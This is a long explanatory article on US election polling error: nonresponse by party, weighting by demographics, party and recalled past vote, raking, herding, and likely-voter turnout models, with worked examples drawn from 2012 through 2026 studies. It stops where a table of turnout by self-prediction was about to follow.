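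### What weighting can and can't repair

Pollsters weight their samples, so differences in response rates don't carry directly into published results. Whether weighting helps depends on who is missing. Imagine a tied race in which half the voters are college graduates, who favor the Democrat 60 to 40, and the other half favor the Republican 60 to 40. At least three patterns of response would produce the same 52.5% to 47.5% split in the sample.

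Graduates might answer polls at a rate of 1.25% and non-graduates at 0.75%, regardless of party. The sample would then have too many graduates, and weighting by education would remove the resulting error.

Democrats might instead answer more often than Republicans at every level of education, for example at 1.05% against 0.95%. The sample then has about the right number of graduates, so weighting by education barely changes it. Weighting by party would correct the excess of Democrats, if the pollster knows how many people from each party the sample should contain.

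A poll can also be wrong when both parties answer at exactly 1%, if the Republicans who answer are not typical of their party. Suppose one voter in ten from each party plans to vote for the other side. If the Republicans who plan to vote for the Democrat answer at 1.5%, and the loyal ones at 0.94%, then 15% of the Republicans in the sample support the Democrat instead of 10%. Weighting by education or party does not correct this error, because the sample already has the right number of graduates and Republicans.

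| Who answers too often | Unweighted error | Weighted by education | Weighted by education and party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | +5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Democrats | +5.0 | +4.8 | 0 |
| Republicans voting for the Democrat | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Polls in 2016 included too many college graduates, who were more willing to answer and favored Hillary Clinton. AAPOR's task force on the 2020 polls, led by the political scientist Josh Clinton, reviewed this problem in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022). Only a handful of state polls in 2016 weighted by education, which would have cut the error of one Michigan poll from 14 points to 7. By 2020, 92% of the late state polls with known methods weighted by education, but the average error was larger than in 2016, so too many graduates can't have been the main problem by then.

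For the AAPOR task force's report on 2024 polling, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues reweighted dozens of samples using raw data from 24 pollsters. Without weights, the samples overstated Democrats by 8.6 points on average. Demographic weights reduced this to 5.5 points, and adding respondents' 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4 points in a slightly smaller set of samples. Nonresponse within parties explains only part of the remaining error, because changes in turnout and late decisions also contribute.

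### The swing of October 2012

Some of the best evidence that nonresponse can move polls comes from the 2012 presidential election, when it hurt Democrats in the polls. In mid-September, Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about 4 points in the polling average. After their first debate on October 3, which commentators thought Obama had lost, Romney led in nine of the next twelve polls. Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that most of the apparent swing came from a change in who was answering, rather than from voters changing their minds.

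In Pew's polls, Obama led by 51% to 42% in September and was tied at 46% in early October. Over the same period, the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 fell from 47% to 42%, while the share who remembered voting for John McCain rose from 32% to 37%. Either people had changed their accounts of how they voted in 2008 within three weeks, or a different mix of people was answering. Polls that interview new people each time can't show which happened.

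Gelman and his colleagues therefore ran a survey on the Xbox gaming platform, where the same people could answer day after day. In the last 45 days of the campaign, 345,858 people completed 750,148 interviews. The main analysis used the 83,283 people who joined before the debate and stated their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they did. The debate couldn't change those earlier answers, so the researchers could use them to track which kinds of people took part each day.

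The Xbox sample was 93% male, and two-thirds of it was under 30. The researchers corrected for this imbalance by estimating the vote of each type of person, such as white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California, and then weighting each type by its share of the 2008 electorate. When they defined the types by demographics alone, Obama's share dropped by six points in the four days after the debate, much as it had in the media polls. When they added party, ideology and past vote, it dropped by only two or three points. They estimated that only 0.5% of people switched from Obama to Romney around the debate, and that 0.2% switched the other way.

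A second panel supported this. The research organization RAND paid a fixed group of 3,666 people $2 per interview, and about 80% responded, so the mix of respondents could not change much. Obama's share among major-party supporters never fell below 51% in that panel, while in Pew's polls it dropped from 55% to 48%.

*Mark Palko, Doug Rivers, and Nate Silver scooped us!* (2022) quotes Mark Palko's 2012 explanation that the most intense supporters react most strongly to good or bad news, and that whatever discourages one side encourages the other. The effect reinforces itself, because people whose candidate is rising in the polls are happier and more willing to answer the next poll. The same thing seems to have happened in 2016. According to *Don't believe the bounce* (2016), Trump's supporters were more likely to answer polls after the Republican convention, and Democrats were more likely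 to answer after theirs.

This research is strong evidence that nonresponse can shift polls by several points within days, but it is less informative about the errors in final polls. By the third debate in 2012, Democrats were answering the Xbox survey as readily as they had before the first. A gap that comes and goes with the news can't explain three misses in the same direction. For nonresponse to explain them, Republicans would need to have a more lasting reluctance to answer polls.

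### Who cooperated in 2020

Pollsters usually know almost nothing about the people who hang up on them, unless they sample from the voter file, which lists details such as age, address and registered or estimated party for everyone they call. Clinton, Lapinski and Trussler used these details in *Reluctant Republicans?* (2022) to study telephone polls in 12 states that were part of the 2020 National Exit Poll.

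Likely Democrats were 3 percentage points more likely to cooperate than likely Republicans, and 6 points more likely than independents. These gaps remained after controls for age, gender, race, urban or rural location, local support for Trump and the effects of COVID-19. A 3-point gap causes more error when the overall cooperation rate is low. In an evenly split electorate, cooperation rates of 30% for Democrats and 27% for Republicans would overstate the Democratic margin by 5.3 points, while rates of 60% and 57% would overstate it by 2.6.

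Weighting the samples to cancel the differences between parties reduced the average error on the margin by 4 points. This is the most direct evidence that Republicans' reluctance to answer caused much of the 2020 polling error, although it comes from one set of telephone polls. Sizable errors remained in critical swing states, either because the people who answered were unlike others in their own party or because the voter file had some people's party wrong.

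Global Strategy Group, a Democratic polling firm, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing nearly 30,000 of its interviews from 2020. *Improving Polling Accuracy in 2025 and Beyond* (2025) blames mainly nonresponse that the firm's controls for party and demographics had missed, and to a lesser extent turnout. The firm has an interest in showing that it found and fixed the problem, but it also joined other Democratic firms in a more demanding test. They ran a survey that used payments, mail and in-person visits to get a far higher response rate than ordinary phone polls. The comparison led the firms to a question about how important politics is to people. The answers were related to partisan attitudes, and ordinary polls had too few of certain kinds of voters. The political scientist Amnon Cavari, whose work the Niskanen Center discussed on its podcast, likewise finds that people who refuse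 polls are less educated and less interested in politics.

Polls may have done better in midterms because the Republicans they miss are mostly people who don't care much about politics, many of whom stay home in those elections. Clinton and colleagues raised this possibility before the 2022 election results were known, and warned that good midterm polls wouldn't prove that pollsters had solved the problem. The 2022 polls were nearly unbiased, but the 2024 polls overstated support for Democrats again. This fits the warning, but it also fits explanations that involve Trump himself.

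### What the 2020 task force could not establish

Clinton's task force had polls from many firms and access to voter files, but it still couldn't say which kind of nonresponse was responsible. It ruled out several other causes, including respondents who hid their support for Trump. It then took 19 telephone polls and reweighted each one until it matched the actual result, to see which groups had to grow or shrink. These are some of the figures for a national poll:

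| Group | Share with the original weights | Share after matching the result |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 30.7% | 33.7% |
| Democrats | 35.7% | 33.5% |
| College graduates | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Aged 65 or over | 24.4% | 24.6% |
| White | 67.2% | 68.0% |

Weighting the poll to match the election result hardly changed the sizes of the demographic groups but changed the sizes of the parties a lot. This could mean that the poll had too few Republicans, but the task force pointed out that the method would give the same answer in other cases too. Suppose the only people missing were independents who supported Trump. To match the result, the method would have to count the Trump voters in the poll more heavily, and most of those are Republicans. It would increase the number of Republicans even if the poll had the right number to begin with.

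Some evidence suggests that the problem lay partly within groups. Trump won Wisconsin by about 1 point in 2016. In a 2020 Wisconsin poll, respondents who had voted in 2016 reported having supported him by 3 points, so the sample had enough of his former voters. But for the poll to match the 2020 result, those respondents would have needed to support him by 12 points in 2016. The former Trump voters who answered may have been more willing to switch to Joe Biden than those who didn't. Alternatively, Trump's 2016 voters may have turned out again at a higher rate than Hillary Clinton's, or the error may have been among people who hadn't voted in 2016.

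That last group was large, and the polls measured it badly. In one Michigan poll, 14% of respondents hadn't voted in 2016, and those with a preference supported Biden by 56 points. New voters made up 27% of the actual electorate according to one voter file and 34% according to another, and a crude calculation from the vote totals suggests that they supported Biden by only about 18 points. The poll may therefore have included too few new voters and too high a share of Biden supporters among them, two errors that would partly offset each other.

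The task force concluded that nonresponse caused at least some of the error, but it couldn't identify the main type of nonresponse without knowing how the people who didn't answer had voted.

### Who was missing in 2024

Pasek and colleagues compared the answers of 2024 poll respondents with the actual vote in their counties. In the most Republican counties, polls consistently overstated Democratic support. A pollster could therefore interview the right number of people in rural Texas and still reach too many Democrats there. The task force considered this the most consequential of the three gaps it found among groups of voters.

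The 2020 report has a similar result. The counties where Trump was strongest held a fifth of voters and made up 23% of the sample in one national poll that year. Although these counties were slightly overrepresented, the poll had a large error in how they voted. Both findings suggest that weighting by region won't solve the problem, because the missing Republicans live in the same areas as the Democrats who answer.

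The 2024 polls also slightly overstated Republican support in the most Democratic counties, so part of the pattern could come from pollsters having the wrong county for some respondents. Such mistakes would make heavily Republican and heavily Democratic counties both look more evenly split. But the errors were larger in Republican counties, so wrong county records are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The data also come only from pollsters who volunteered them, and about half the files had no usable county information.

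Polls also underestimated how far Hispanic voters had moved toward Trump, though they got the direction right. Some polls had Harris winning these voters by 25 points, while others had her behind. Post-election studies found a narrower Harris lead than most polls had. If Hispanic voters are about a tenth of the electorate, overstating the Democratic margin among them by 10 points adds 1 point to the national error. That would be a substantial part of a 2.5-point error, but the true overstatement is uncertain because the post-election studies are themselves partly surveys.

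The task force's third group was people who voted in 2024 but not in 2020. They leaned Republican, and pollsters often noticed this but expected too few of them to vote. Nonresponse in this group is hard to separate from errors in predicting turnout, because a pollster can undercount these voters by failing to reach them or by reaching them and deciding they won't vote.

In a panel run by the polling firm SSRS, however, supporters of Trump and of the Democrats were about equally likely to answer most surveys in 2024 once SSRS controlled for demographics, whether or not it also controlled for party. Before mid-July, SSRS recorded which candidate each member preferred, and it tracked who answered its surveys from January to Election Day. The panel's last estimate was roughly a tie, close to the national result.

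But SSRS acknowledges that it could study only people who had already joined its panel, and Republicans may be less willing to join. The Pew Research Center, which also runs a panel, has reported relying more on weighting than it used to in order to represent Republicans. That is compatible with SSRS's result if Republicans' reluctance arises mostly when they are first asked to join a panel, and little of it remains once they are members.

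### Missing Republicans or undecided voters

On average, the 2024 polls had the Democratic share almost exactly right and the Republican share 2.7 points too low. Pasek and his co-authors suggest that this may mean the polls had too few Republicans rather than too many Democrats. That doesn't follow, because the shares in a poll have to add up to 100%, so if Republicans are missing, Democrats become a larger part of the sample. Suppose the electorate is evenly split, and 1.05% of Democrats and 0.95% of Republicans respond because Democrats are unusually willing to answer. The sample would have the same party shares if Republicans were unusually reluctant and the rates were 1% and 0.905%. Either way, the Democratic share would be 2.5 points too high and the Republican share 2.5 points too low.

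If the polls understated the Republican share but got the Democratic share right, the other 2.7 points must have come from people who said they were undecided or named another candidate. Another possible explanation, then, is that the samples were representative and the undecided voters chose Trump and other Republicans at the end.

Both explanations can produce the same errors. If the 2.7 points split evenly between the parties, the polls would understate each party's share by 1.35 points. If the sample also overstated the Democratic share by 1.35 points and understated the Republican share by the same amount, the errors would be 0 for Democrats and −2.7 for Republicans. The errors would be the same if all 2.7 points went to Republicans and the sample were unbiased. The table shows the cases in between.

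| Undecided voters choosing the Republican | Error they explain | Error left over |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 67% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 2.7 | 0 |

Undecided voters would have had to vote Republican by three to one to explain even half the error. That split is possible but very lopsided, and it would have had to be even more so if some of them stayed home.

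The errors in the two candidates' shares in 2020 are weak evidence of which voters the polls missed or overcounted, because they depend on how undecided respondents are treated. Clinton and colleagues found that, with undecided respondents included, polls had Trump's share 3.3 points too low and Biden's 1.0 too high, which looks like missing Trump voters. With undecided respondents excluded from the same polls, Trump's share was only 1.4 points too low and Biden's was 3.1 too high, which looks like too many Biden voters.

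Data from 2020 also provide direct evidence against the rival explanation. Only about 3.5% of respondents in late polls chose neither Biden nor Trump, too few to account for the error even if all of them had voted for Trump. According to exit polls, about 5% of voters decided in the last week. They favored Trump nationally, but by too little to move the margin by one point, and they favored Biden in six of the seven states the task force examined.

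The case is less clear for 2024, when the error was smaller and undecided voters could account for more of it. Still, the raw samples leaned Democratic by 8.6 points, and the polls were wrong in particular kinds of counties, which a late swing among undecided voters wouldn't easily explain. Most likely, undecided voters contributed some of the error, and the makeup of the samples and turnout together contributed more. The shares can't show whether the samples had too few Republicans, too many Democrats or the wrong members of either party.

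### Fake respondents

Bogus respondents in opt-in online polls can distort a sample even if every real voter is equally willing to answer. Dimock warns that these respondents now include bot farms that use AI, and have become more sophisticated and harder to remove.

Fake respondents who answer at random shrink the lead of whichever party is ahead. If they make up 5% of a sample, a 10-point lead becomes 9.5 points. The error is larger if the fake answers favor one party. In a tied race, if 5% of respondents were fake and chose the Democrat by 75 to 25, the poll would show a false Democratic lead of 2.5 points. One program filling in hundreds of questionnaires seems more likely to favor one party consistently than hundreds of bored people clicking at random.

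The errors can be much larger within small groups. If bots often claim to be young or Hispanic, they may make up a large share of those respondents, and weighting increases their influence if the poll has too few respondents from those groups. But bots that answer at random would have pulled the results for Hispanic voters toward an even split, so they can't explain why the 2024 polls overstated Harris's lead among Hispanic voters.

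## Weighting samples by party and past vote

If Democrats answer polls more readily than Republicans of the same age, race and education, weighting by demographics still leaves the sample too Democratic. Most national polls therefore also use political weights. Kennedy describes this growing practice as controversial but modestly helpful.

Pollsters used to be much warier of weighting by party. The blog Mystery Pollster (2005) published a letter in which Pew's Scott Keeter wrote of "the perils of weighting party ID to an arbitrary parameter". Unlike age, a person's party can change when the president has a bad month, so a pollster who holds party fixed can erase a real change in opinion. Pew nevertheless began weighting its own panel by party in 2014, and added past vote in June 2025.

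### Where the targets come from

Pollsters can weight by the party people say they identify with, how they say they voted in the last presidential election, or their party in the voter file. No official count of party identification exists, so the weighting target has to come from another survey. Past vote has an official count, but people misreport how they voted. Party registration is an official record in only some states, and vendors' estimates for the rest are sometimes wrong. AAPOR found that 2024 polls that weighted by self-reported party were sometimes more accurate than others, while polls that weighted by party registration were sometimes less accurate.

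Many pollsters take their party target from Pew's annual reference survey, NPORS. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) describes how SSRS mailed invitations to a sample of home addresses between January 30 and June 18, then sent a paper questionnaire to people who hadn't responded online. Of the 5,511 people who took part, 2,694 responded on paper, 2,473 online and 344 by phone. This method is slow and expensive, but it has a relatively high response rate and reaches more Republicans than most surveys.

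Demographic targets come from much larger samples. Pew Research Center (2026) takes its panel's targets for age, race and education from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Morris (2026) calls the targets for party and past vote "pseudo-official" by comparison. NPORS has its own margin of error, and since 2025 Pew has also weighted it by recalled vote, so any errors in people's recall can affect the party target too.

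### Raking

Pollsters with several targets usually use raking, in which they adjust the weights to match one target at a time and repeat until the sample matches all of them.

Suppose a sample of 100 past voters has 60 college graduates, of whom 36 voted Democratic last time and 24 Republican. The 40 non-graduates split evenly. The targets are 40% graduates and an even split in past vote. The pollster first counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a half. Graduates are now 40% of the sample, but past Democratic voters are still 54%. The pollster then scales past Democratic voters down to 50% and past Republican voters up to 50%. This moves the graduate share slightly off 40%, so the pollster adjusts education again.

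| | Graduates | Past Democratic voters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sample | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| After matching education | 40.0% | 54.0% |
| After matching past vote | 39.6% | 50.0% |
| After matching education again | 40.0% | 50.0% |

Real polls have a dozen or more targets and need more rounds. The advantage of raking is that the pollster needs only the total for each characteristic. Nobody has an official count of graduates who voted for Trump, but the census provides the number of graduates and the states provide the number of Trump votes.

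### One poll with four party targets

Pollsters who weight by party have to decide whether people who only lean toward a party count as members. In Pew's 2026 reference survey, 29% of adults called themselves Democrats and 28% called themselves Republicans. Including those who leaned toward a party when asked raises the shares to 47% and 43%.

In *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, Morris tested how much the choice of weighting target matters. He took the Strength In Numbers polls from May to July 2026, which the firm Verasight had weighted to a three-year average of Pew's party figures, and reweighted them to other targets.

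| Party target | Democratic lead for the House |
|---|---|
| Average of 2023 to 2025, leaners counted as independents (as published) | 7.1 |
| 2026 figures, leaners counted as independents | 7.9 |
| 2026 figures, leaners counted with their party | 8.7 |
| 2026 figures, leaners as separate groups | 9.2 |

These differences are smaller than they could have been because the polls were also weighted to the 2024 presidential result. When the new party target reduced the share of Republicans, raking restored the balance of past votes by giving more weight to Trump voters who called themselves independents. Without the past-vote target, switching to the 2026 party figures raised the Democratic lead from 7.1 to 10.0 points and shifted the sample's 2024 vote from Trump by about 1 point to Harris by 2.

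More detailed targets also add uncertainty, because Pew's estimate of a small group such as Republican-leaning independents is less precise than its estimate of all independents. Morris calculated a total margin of error on the lead of ±2.9 points for the published version and ±3.4 for the version that treated leaners as separate groups. The targets also go out of date. By the November election, the newest interviews in the 2026 reference survey were almost five months old.

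### How much political weights help

The broadest test for 2024 is AAPOR's reweighting experiment on 59 samples. Weighting by demographics cut the mean signed error from +8.6 points to +5.5, and also weighting by 2020 vote cut it to +3.4.

The last step, weighting by past vote, looks slightly more effective than it was because it excludes 11 samples that didn't record the 2020 vote. Without those samples, demographic weights alone gave an error of +5.1, so adding past vote removed roughly 1.7 points, or about a third of the remaining error.

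Morris ran a similar test on the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of about 60,000 people. He reported Trump's share of the two-party vote, which gives these signed errors on the margin:

| Weights | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | +11.6 | +15.0 |
| Plus party, leaners counted as independents | +5.0 | +4.6 |
| Plus party, leaners counted with their party | +4.6 | +1.6 |

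Weighting by party removed more than half of the error in both 2020 and 2024. Counting independents who lean toward a party as members of that party nearly eliminated the rest in 2024. It barely helped in 2020, when the Democrats and Republicans who answered polls may have differed from the rest of their parties. The 2020 results therefore gave pollsters little reason to prefer the method that worked best in 2024.

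Published polls show smaller benefits. Polls weighted by party identification did slightly better, but the weights may not be the reason, since pollsters who use them also tend to use other careful methods. Weighting by past vote had inconsistent results, and some firms did about as well without it.

Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* gives three reasons for adopting past-vote weights in 2025. Its polls had underestimated Trump's support again in 2024 even though they were already weighted by party. States had just finished updating their records of who voted, which let Pew check which panel members had voted. New research from May 2025 found that past-vote weights usually improved accuracy or at least did no harm, whereas older studies had found that they could make polls less accurate.

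Pew thinks the older studies may no longer apply because nonresponse has changed. A fixed correction works better against an error that repeats than against one that keeps changing direction, as polling error did before 2016. Pew says it could drop the adjustment if polling errors become random again.

Adding past vote to its weights made little difference to Pew's results. Of 184 estimates from two of its 2025 surveys, 182 changed by 1 point or less. Weighting by party had already made most of the correction, since most people vote for their own party. Past vote adds information about the people who don't, such as Democrats who voted for Trump.

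### False recall of past votes

Weighting by past vote depends on people reporting that vote correctly. The polling firm YouGov checked this by re-asking about 17,000 panel members who had reported their vote right after the 2020 election. Two years after the election, 98% of Biden voters and 97% of Trump voters gave the same answer. In the weeks before the 2024 election, only 77% of Biden voters and 74% of Trump voters did. The error rates were similar for the two groups, which suggests that the errors added noise to the 2024 polls without favoring either side much.

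Recall errors do more damage when they favor one side. Nate Cohn, who runs the New York Times polls, argues that people tend to claim they voted for the winner. In 2004 pre-election polls, for example, respondents said they had voted for George W. Bush over Al Gore by 7 points in 2000, although Gore had received slightly more votes. Cohn explained this in a comment on *A question for Nate Cohn at the New York Times*, a 2024 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

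Another reader of the post used five voters to show how misreported past votes can distort a poll. Three voted for party A last time and two for party B, and all five plan to vote the same way again. But one party B voter now claims to have voted for A, so the recalled vote is four to one. To restore the true split of three to two, the pollster gives each reported A voter a weight of 0.75 and the one reported B voter a weight of 2. The two party B supporters then count for 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 out of 5, or 55%, instead of the correct 40% that the unweighted poll would have shown.

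Weighting by past vote generally understates a party if too many people claim to have voted for it. Cohn therefore expected these weights to help the party that lost the last election, which for the 2024 polls meant the Republicans. The discussion includes his figures for how recalled-vote weights would have changed that fall's state polls by the Times and Siena College. Positive numbers are Harris leads.

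| State | As published | With recalled-vote weights | Election result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | +4 | −1 | −1.7 |
| Michigan | +1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| Wisconsin | +2 | −1 | −0.9 |
| North Carolina | −3 | −6 | −3.2 |
| Georgia | −4 | −6 | −2.2 |
| Arizona | −5 | −3 | −5.5 |

The weights moved five of the six polls toward Trump. They would have brought the polls closer to the result in the three northern states but further from it in the three southern ones. The average signed error would have gone from about +1.7 to −0.5. The Times took these polls weeks before the election, so opinion may have shifted afterward, but they don't show that the weights made polls reliably more or less accurate.

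*Total Recall Bias*, a 2026 analysis by Nuttycombe and Foley from the election research group State Navigate, cites Dutch, Canadian, French and Norwegian panels in which people's memory of their vote drifted toward the party they currently preferred, which isn't always the party that won. Some people may therefore wrongly report having voted for a president's party while the president is popular, and some who did vote for it may stop reporting that later. If voters who are unhappy with Trump stop saying they voted for him in 2024, those who still say so will be unusually loyal. Weighting them up to Trump's actual share of the vote then overstates Republican support.

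By October 2026, some people who had voted for Trump in 2024 no longer said so. Raw Story's *Pollster flags Trump voter phenomenon* (2026) describes a test in which Morris compared what 2,028 people said about their 2024 vote with what they had told Verasight when they joined its panel. About 6% of Trump voters had changed their answer, and half of those now said they had voted for Harris. Harris voters switched to Trump less than half as often. This comparison is based on only 22 people who switched from Trump to Harris and 11 who switched from Harris to Trump, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

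Morris had earlier estimated from simulations that this kind of recall error was reducing the Democratic lead by about 0.8 points. Nuttycombe and Foley put the reduction at 1 to 2 points. They have a stake in the question because State Navigate runs polls and usually doesn't weight them by past vote.

In August, Morris (2026) had looked for the same problem in another way and found no sign of it. He used age, race, education, neighborhood and similar traits to predict how likely each respondent was to have supported Trump. If only Trump's most loyal voters still admitted supporting him, the average prediction among respondents who said they had supported him should have risen. It fell by 0.4 points between May 2025 and August 2026, well within the margin of error. But this test can't detect the loss of disillusioned Trump voters from this group if they resemble the loyal ones in all these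 traits.

The best protection against misremembered votes is to ask people soon after they vote and record their answers. Pew does this with its panel, and Verasight has the answers people gave when they joined. Pollsters who interview new people each time have to rely on memories that may be years old.

### How past-vote weights can cause the opposite error

Past-vote weights can also cause an error when everyone remembers correctly, because the people who voted last time won't all vote again.

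Suppose 100 people voted Republican in the last election and 100 voted Democratic, and that 70 of the Republicans and 78 of the Democrats vote in the next one. Past Democratic voters then outnumber past Republican voters by 8 in an electorate of 148, or 5.4 percentage points. If nobody changes sides, the Democrat wins by the same margin.

A pollster who selects the likely voters and then weights them to match the past election result scales both groups to 74. The poll then shows a tie, a signed error of −5.4, because the pollster has treated a real difference in turnout as a fault in the sample.

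The previous election's result is the right target for the 200 people who voted last time. If the pollster weights the full sample to match it before estimating who will vote, the Democratic lead can reappear. AAPOR's task force warned in its 2024 report that the other approach, forcing a sample to match the past electorate, makes a poll less responsive to real change.

Doing without political weights isn't safe either. Suppose that Democrats are also 10% more likely than Republicans to answer the poll, so that the sample has 110 past Democratic voters for every 100 past Republican ones. If the pollster correctly identifies who will vote, the three approaches give these results:

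| Method | Past Democratic voters | Past Republican voters | Democratic lead | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No political weights | 85.8 | 70 | +10.1 | +4.7 |
| Likely voters forced to match the old result | 74 | 74 | 0 | −5.4 |
| Full sample matched to the old result, then turnout | 78 | 70 | +5.4 | 0 |

In this example, forcing the likely voters to match the old result causes a larger error than using no political weights at all.

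A turnout gap and a response gap look the same in a sample of likely voters. If past supporters of the two parties vote again at rates d and r, the lead is (d − r)/(d + r), which is also the formula for the error from unequal response rates. A pollster whose likely voters include too many Harris supporters can't tell from that fact alone whether Democrats are more eager to vote or more eager to answer polls. According to Keeter, both were true in 2026.

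The third method depends on an accurate turnout estimate. If the pollster assumes that both parties' voters will return at the same rate, the lead disappears again. The method worked in 2026, when Morris weighted all the adults in his poll to Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024. Respondents who said they would definitely vote had supported Harris by 5.2 points, and a large survey of actual voters later found that the 2026 electorate had supported her by about 5. Weighting these likely voters to the 2024 result would have removed a real difference of nearly 7 points between them and the 2024 electorate.

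Some pollsters seem to have made this mistake in Virginia's 2025 race for governor. According to Nuttycombe and Foley, the recalled 2024 vote in the polls that published it matched the state's actual presidential result on average. The exit poll found that 2025 voters had supported Harris by 11.7 points, about twice her actual margin in the state. Morris told Krugman, in *After the Dem Sweep*, that pollsters who matched their samples to the 2024 electorate understated Democrats in 2025 more than other pollsters did.

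The error can also go the other way. If 78 past Republicans and 70 past Democrats return, weighting the likely voters to the old result overstates the Democrat by 5.4 points. Something like this may have happened in 2024, when turnout rose in counties that had supported Trump in 2020 and fell in counties that had supported Biden. Most polls assumed an electorate much like that of 2020. AAPOR attributes a moderate share of the remaining error to this assumption, which would help explain why its own samples still overstated Democrats by 3.4 points after it matched them to the 2020 vote.

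When pollsters weight likely voters by past vote, they understate support for whichever party's past supporters are more likely to vote again. The weighting therefore does not consistently favor either party.

### Why polls with similar targets agree

Weighting by party or past vote makes polls agree more closely, even when pollsters work independently. It could therefore help explain the close agreement of swing-state polls in 2024, which led some observers to suspect pollsters of herding (adjusting or withholding a poll so that it agrees with those already published).

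In a random sample of 1,000 people in a tied race, the margin has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points from chance alone. Most of this comes from luck in how many people from each side end up in the sample. If the pollster fixes the numbers of past Democratic and Republican voters, the only luck left is in how many of them have changed sides. With 95% of each group staying loyal, the standard deviation becomes

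√(4 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000)

which is about 1.4 points. Polls can therefore be closer together than the usual margin of error implies without anyone cheating.

The polls will still share any error in the target. With 95% loyalty, a target that is 5 points too Republican on the margin makes every poll that uses it about 4.5 points too Republican. A reader could easily mistake agreement among 20 such polls for a sign that they are right.

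To test for herding, AAPOR compared each poll with the average of other polls from the seven days before its release and with the average from the seven days after. If a pollster copies published polls, its results should be closer to the earlier average, since the later polls haven't been published yet. Across all firms, AAPOR found no significant difference. One firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier average, but with dozens of firms tested, one such result could be chance.

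This test has trouble detecting herding when a race is stable. If the average is the same before and after a poll comes out, a poll that copies it will be about as close to the earlier average as to the later one. AAPOR's reweighting experiment provides separate evidence. In the samples that recorded the 2020 vote, the errors had a standard deviation of 7.5 points without weights, 5.2 with demographic weights, and about 4.1 when the 2020 vote was added to those weights. The pollsters' own weights had produced 4.8, so ordinary weighting was enough to explain how closely these polls agreed.

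Pollsters' choice of method can still move their results toward a familiar answer. Political Wire (2024) reported that in October 2024 Cohn described "two parallel universes" of polls. Polls weighted by recalled vote looked like a repeat of the 2020 election, with a clear national lead for Harris and very close swing states. The others showed a narrower national lead for Harris and a small advantage for her in the northern swing states. Both groups were partly right, since Trump won the national vote by 1.5 points and narrowly won the northern swing states.

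Cohn suspected that the resemblance to 2020 came partly from which pollsters used the weights. Firms with very Democratic samples were worried about missing again, he wrote, and used recalled vote to "bludgeon their results toward plausibility". A pollster who does this isn't copying other polls, so AAPOR's test might not detect it. But if many pollsters choose their weights because the last election's result looks believable, their polls will agree and may all be slow to show that the electorate has changed.

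## Estimating who will vote

Even a perfectly weighted sample of registered voters includes many people who will not vote. Pollsters use likely-voter models to exclude them or give them less weight, and errors in these models can favor either party.

Suppose a poll reaches 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, and 70% of the Democrats and 60% of the Republicans vote. The electorate has 350 Democrats and 300 Republicans, so the Democrat wins by 50 votes out of 650, or 7.7 points. A model that gives everyone a 65% chance of voting counts 325 people on each side and shows a tie. The signed error is −7.7, even though the pollster forecast total turnout exactly. If 70% of the Republicans and 60% of the Democrats had voted, the same model would have had an error of +7.7.

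Pew Research Center's *Can Likely Voter Models Be Improved?* (2016) describes a real gap of about this size. Pew interviewed 2,424 registered voters before and after the 2014 midterms and checked the voter file to see who had voted. In September, 42% supported the Democrat for the House and 38% the Republican. But only 61% of the Democrat's supporters voted, compared with 73% of the Republican's. Out of every 100 people in the sample, about 26 Democratic supporters, 28 Republican supporters and nine others voted. Among these 63 voters, the Republican led 44% to 41%, so turnout alone had changed a 4-point Democratic lead into a 3-point Republican one.

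### Four kinds of likely-voter model

The simplest model uses a single question about whether people intend to vote, but it excludes too few people. In Pew's sample, 90% said they would definitely or probably vote, but only 63% did. Of those who said "definitely", 77% voted, compared with 36% of those who said "probably".

Some pollsters instead combine several questions into a score. Paul Perry of Gallup developed the best-known version in the 1950s and 1960s. Its seven questions cover interest in the election, past voting and intention to vote, and each answer that suggests a person will vote earns a point. People too young to have voted before get extra points. The pollster then estimates turnout and keeps the highest scorers until they make up that share of the sample. Pew assumed that 60% of its registered voters would vote. Since 48% scored seven and 15% scored six, it counted all the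 sevens and gave each six a weight of 0.8 to supply the other 12%. It excluded everyone who scored five or less, although they made up 22% of the actual voters.

Pollsters can also use the vote history in the voter file. Of the people in Pew's sample who had voted in the 2010 midterms, 84% voted again in 2014, compared with 36% of those with no record of voting in 2010. Vote history doesn't depend on people's memory or honesty, but it is little help in predicting whether newly eligible or newly interested people will vote.

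The most elaborate models estimate a probability of voting for each respondent. The pollster takes data from an earlier election and fits an equation such as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a person votes. The x's are facts about that person, such as age, past votes and stated intention to vote, and the b's measure how strongly each fact was related to turnout. The pollster then applies the equation to the new poll and weights each respondent by p, so someone with a 30% chance of voting counts as three-tenths of a voter.

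Weighting respondents by their probability of voting keeps information that a cut-off discards. Suppose a sample has 400 regular voters, who split evenly and each have a 90% chance of voting, and 600 occasional voters, who favor the Republican 60 to 40 and each have a 30% chance. About 360 regular and 180 occasional voters will turn out, and the Republican will win by 6.7 points. Weighting by probability gives that margin, while a cut-off that drops the occasional voters shows a tie.

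Most pollsters combine these methods. Of the 29 firms that told AAPOR how they modeled likely voters in 2024, 26 used respondents' stated likelihood of voting and 18 used voter-file records. Fourteen sorted respondents into voters and nonvoters, 11 assigned each respondent a probability of voting, and three did both.

### How well people predict their own voting

*Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) compares what people said before three elections with official records of who voted, using seven surveys and 29,403 interviews. The table shows the percentage of each group that voted. "Regular" people had voted in both of two earlier elections, and "irregular" people had voted in neither.

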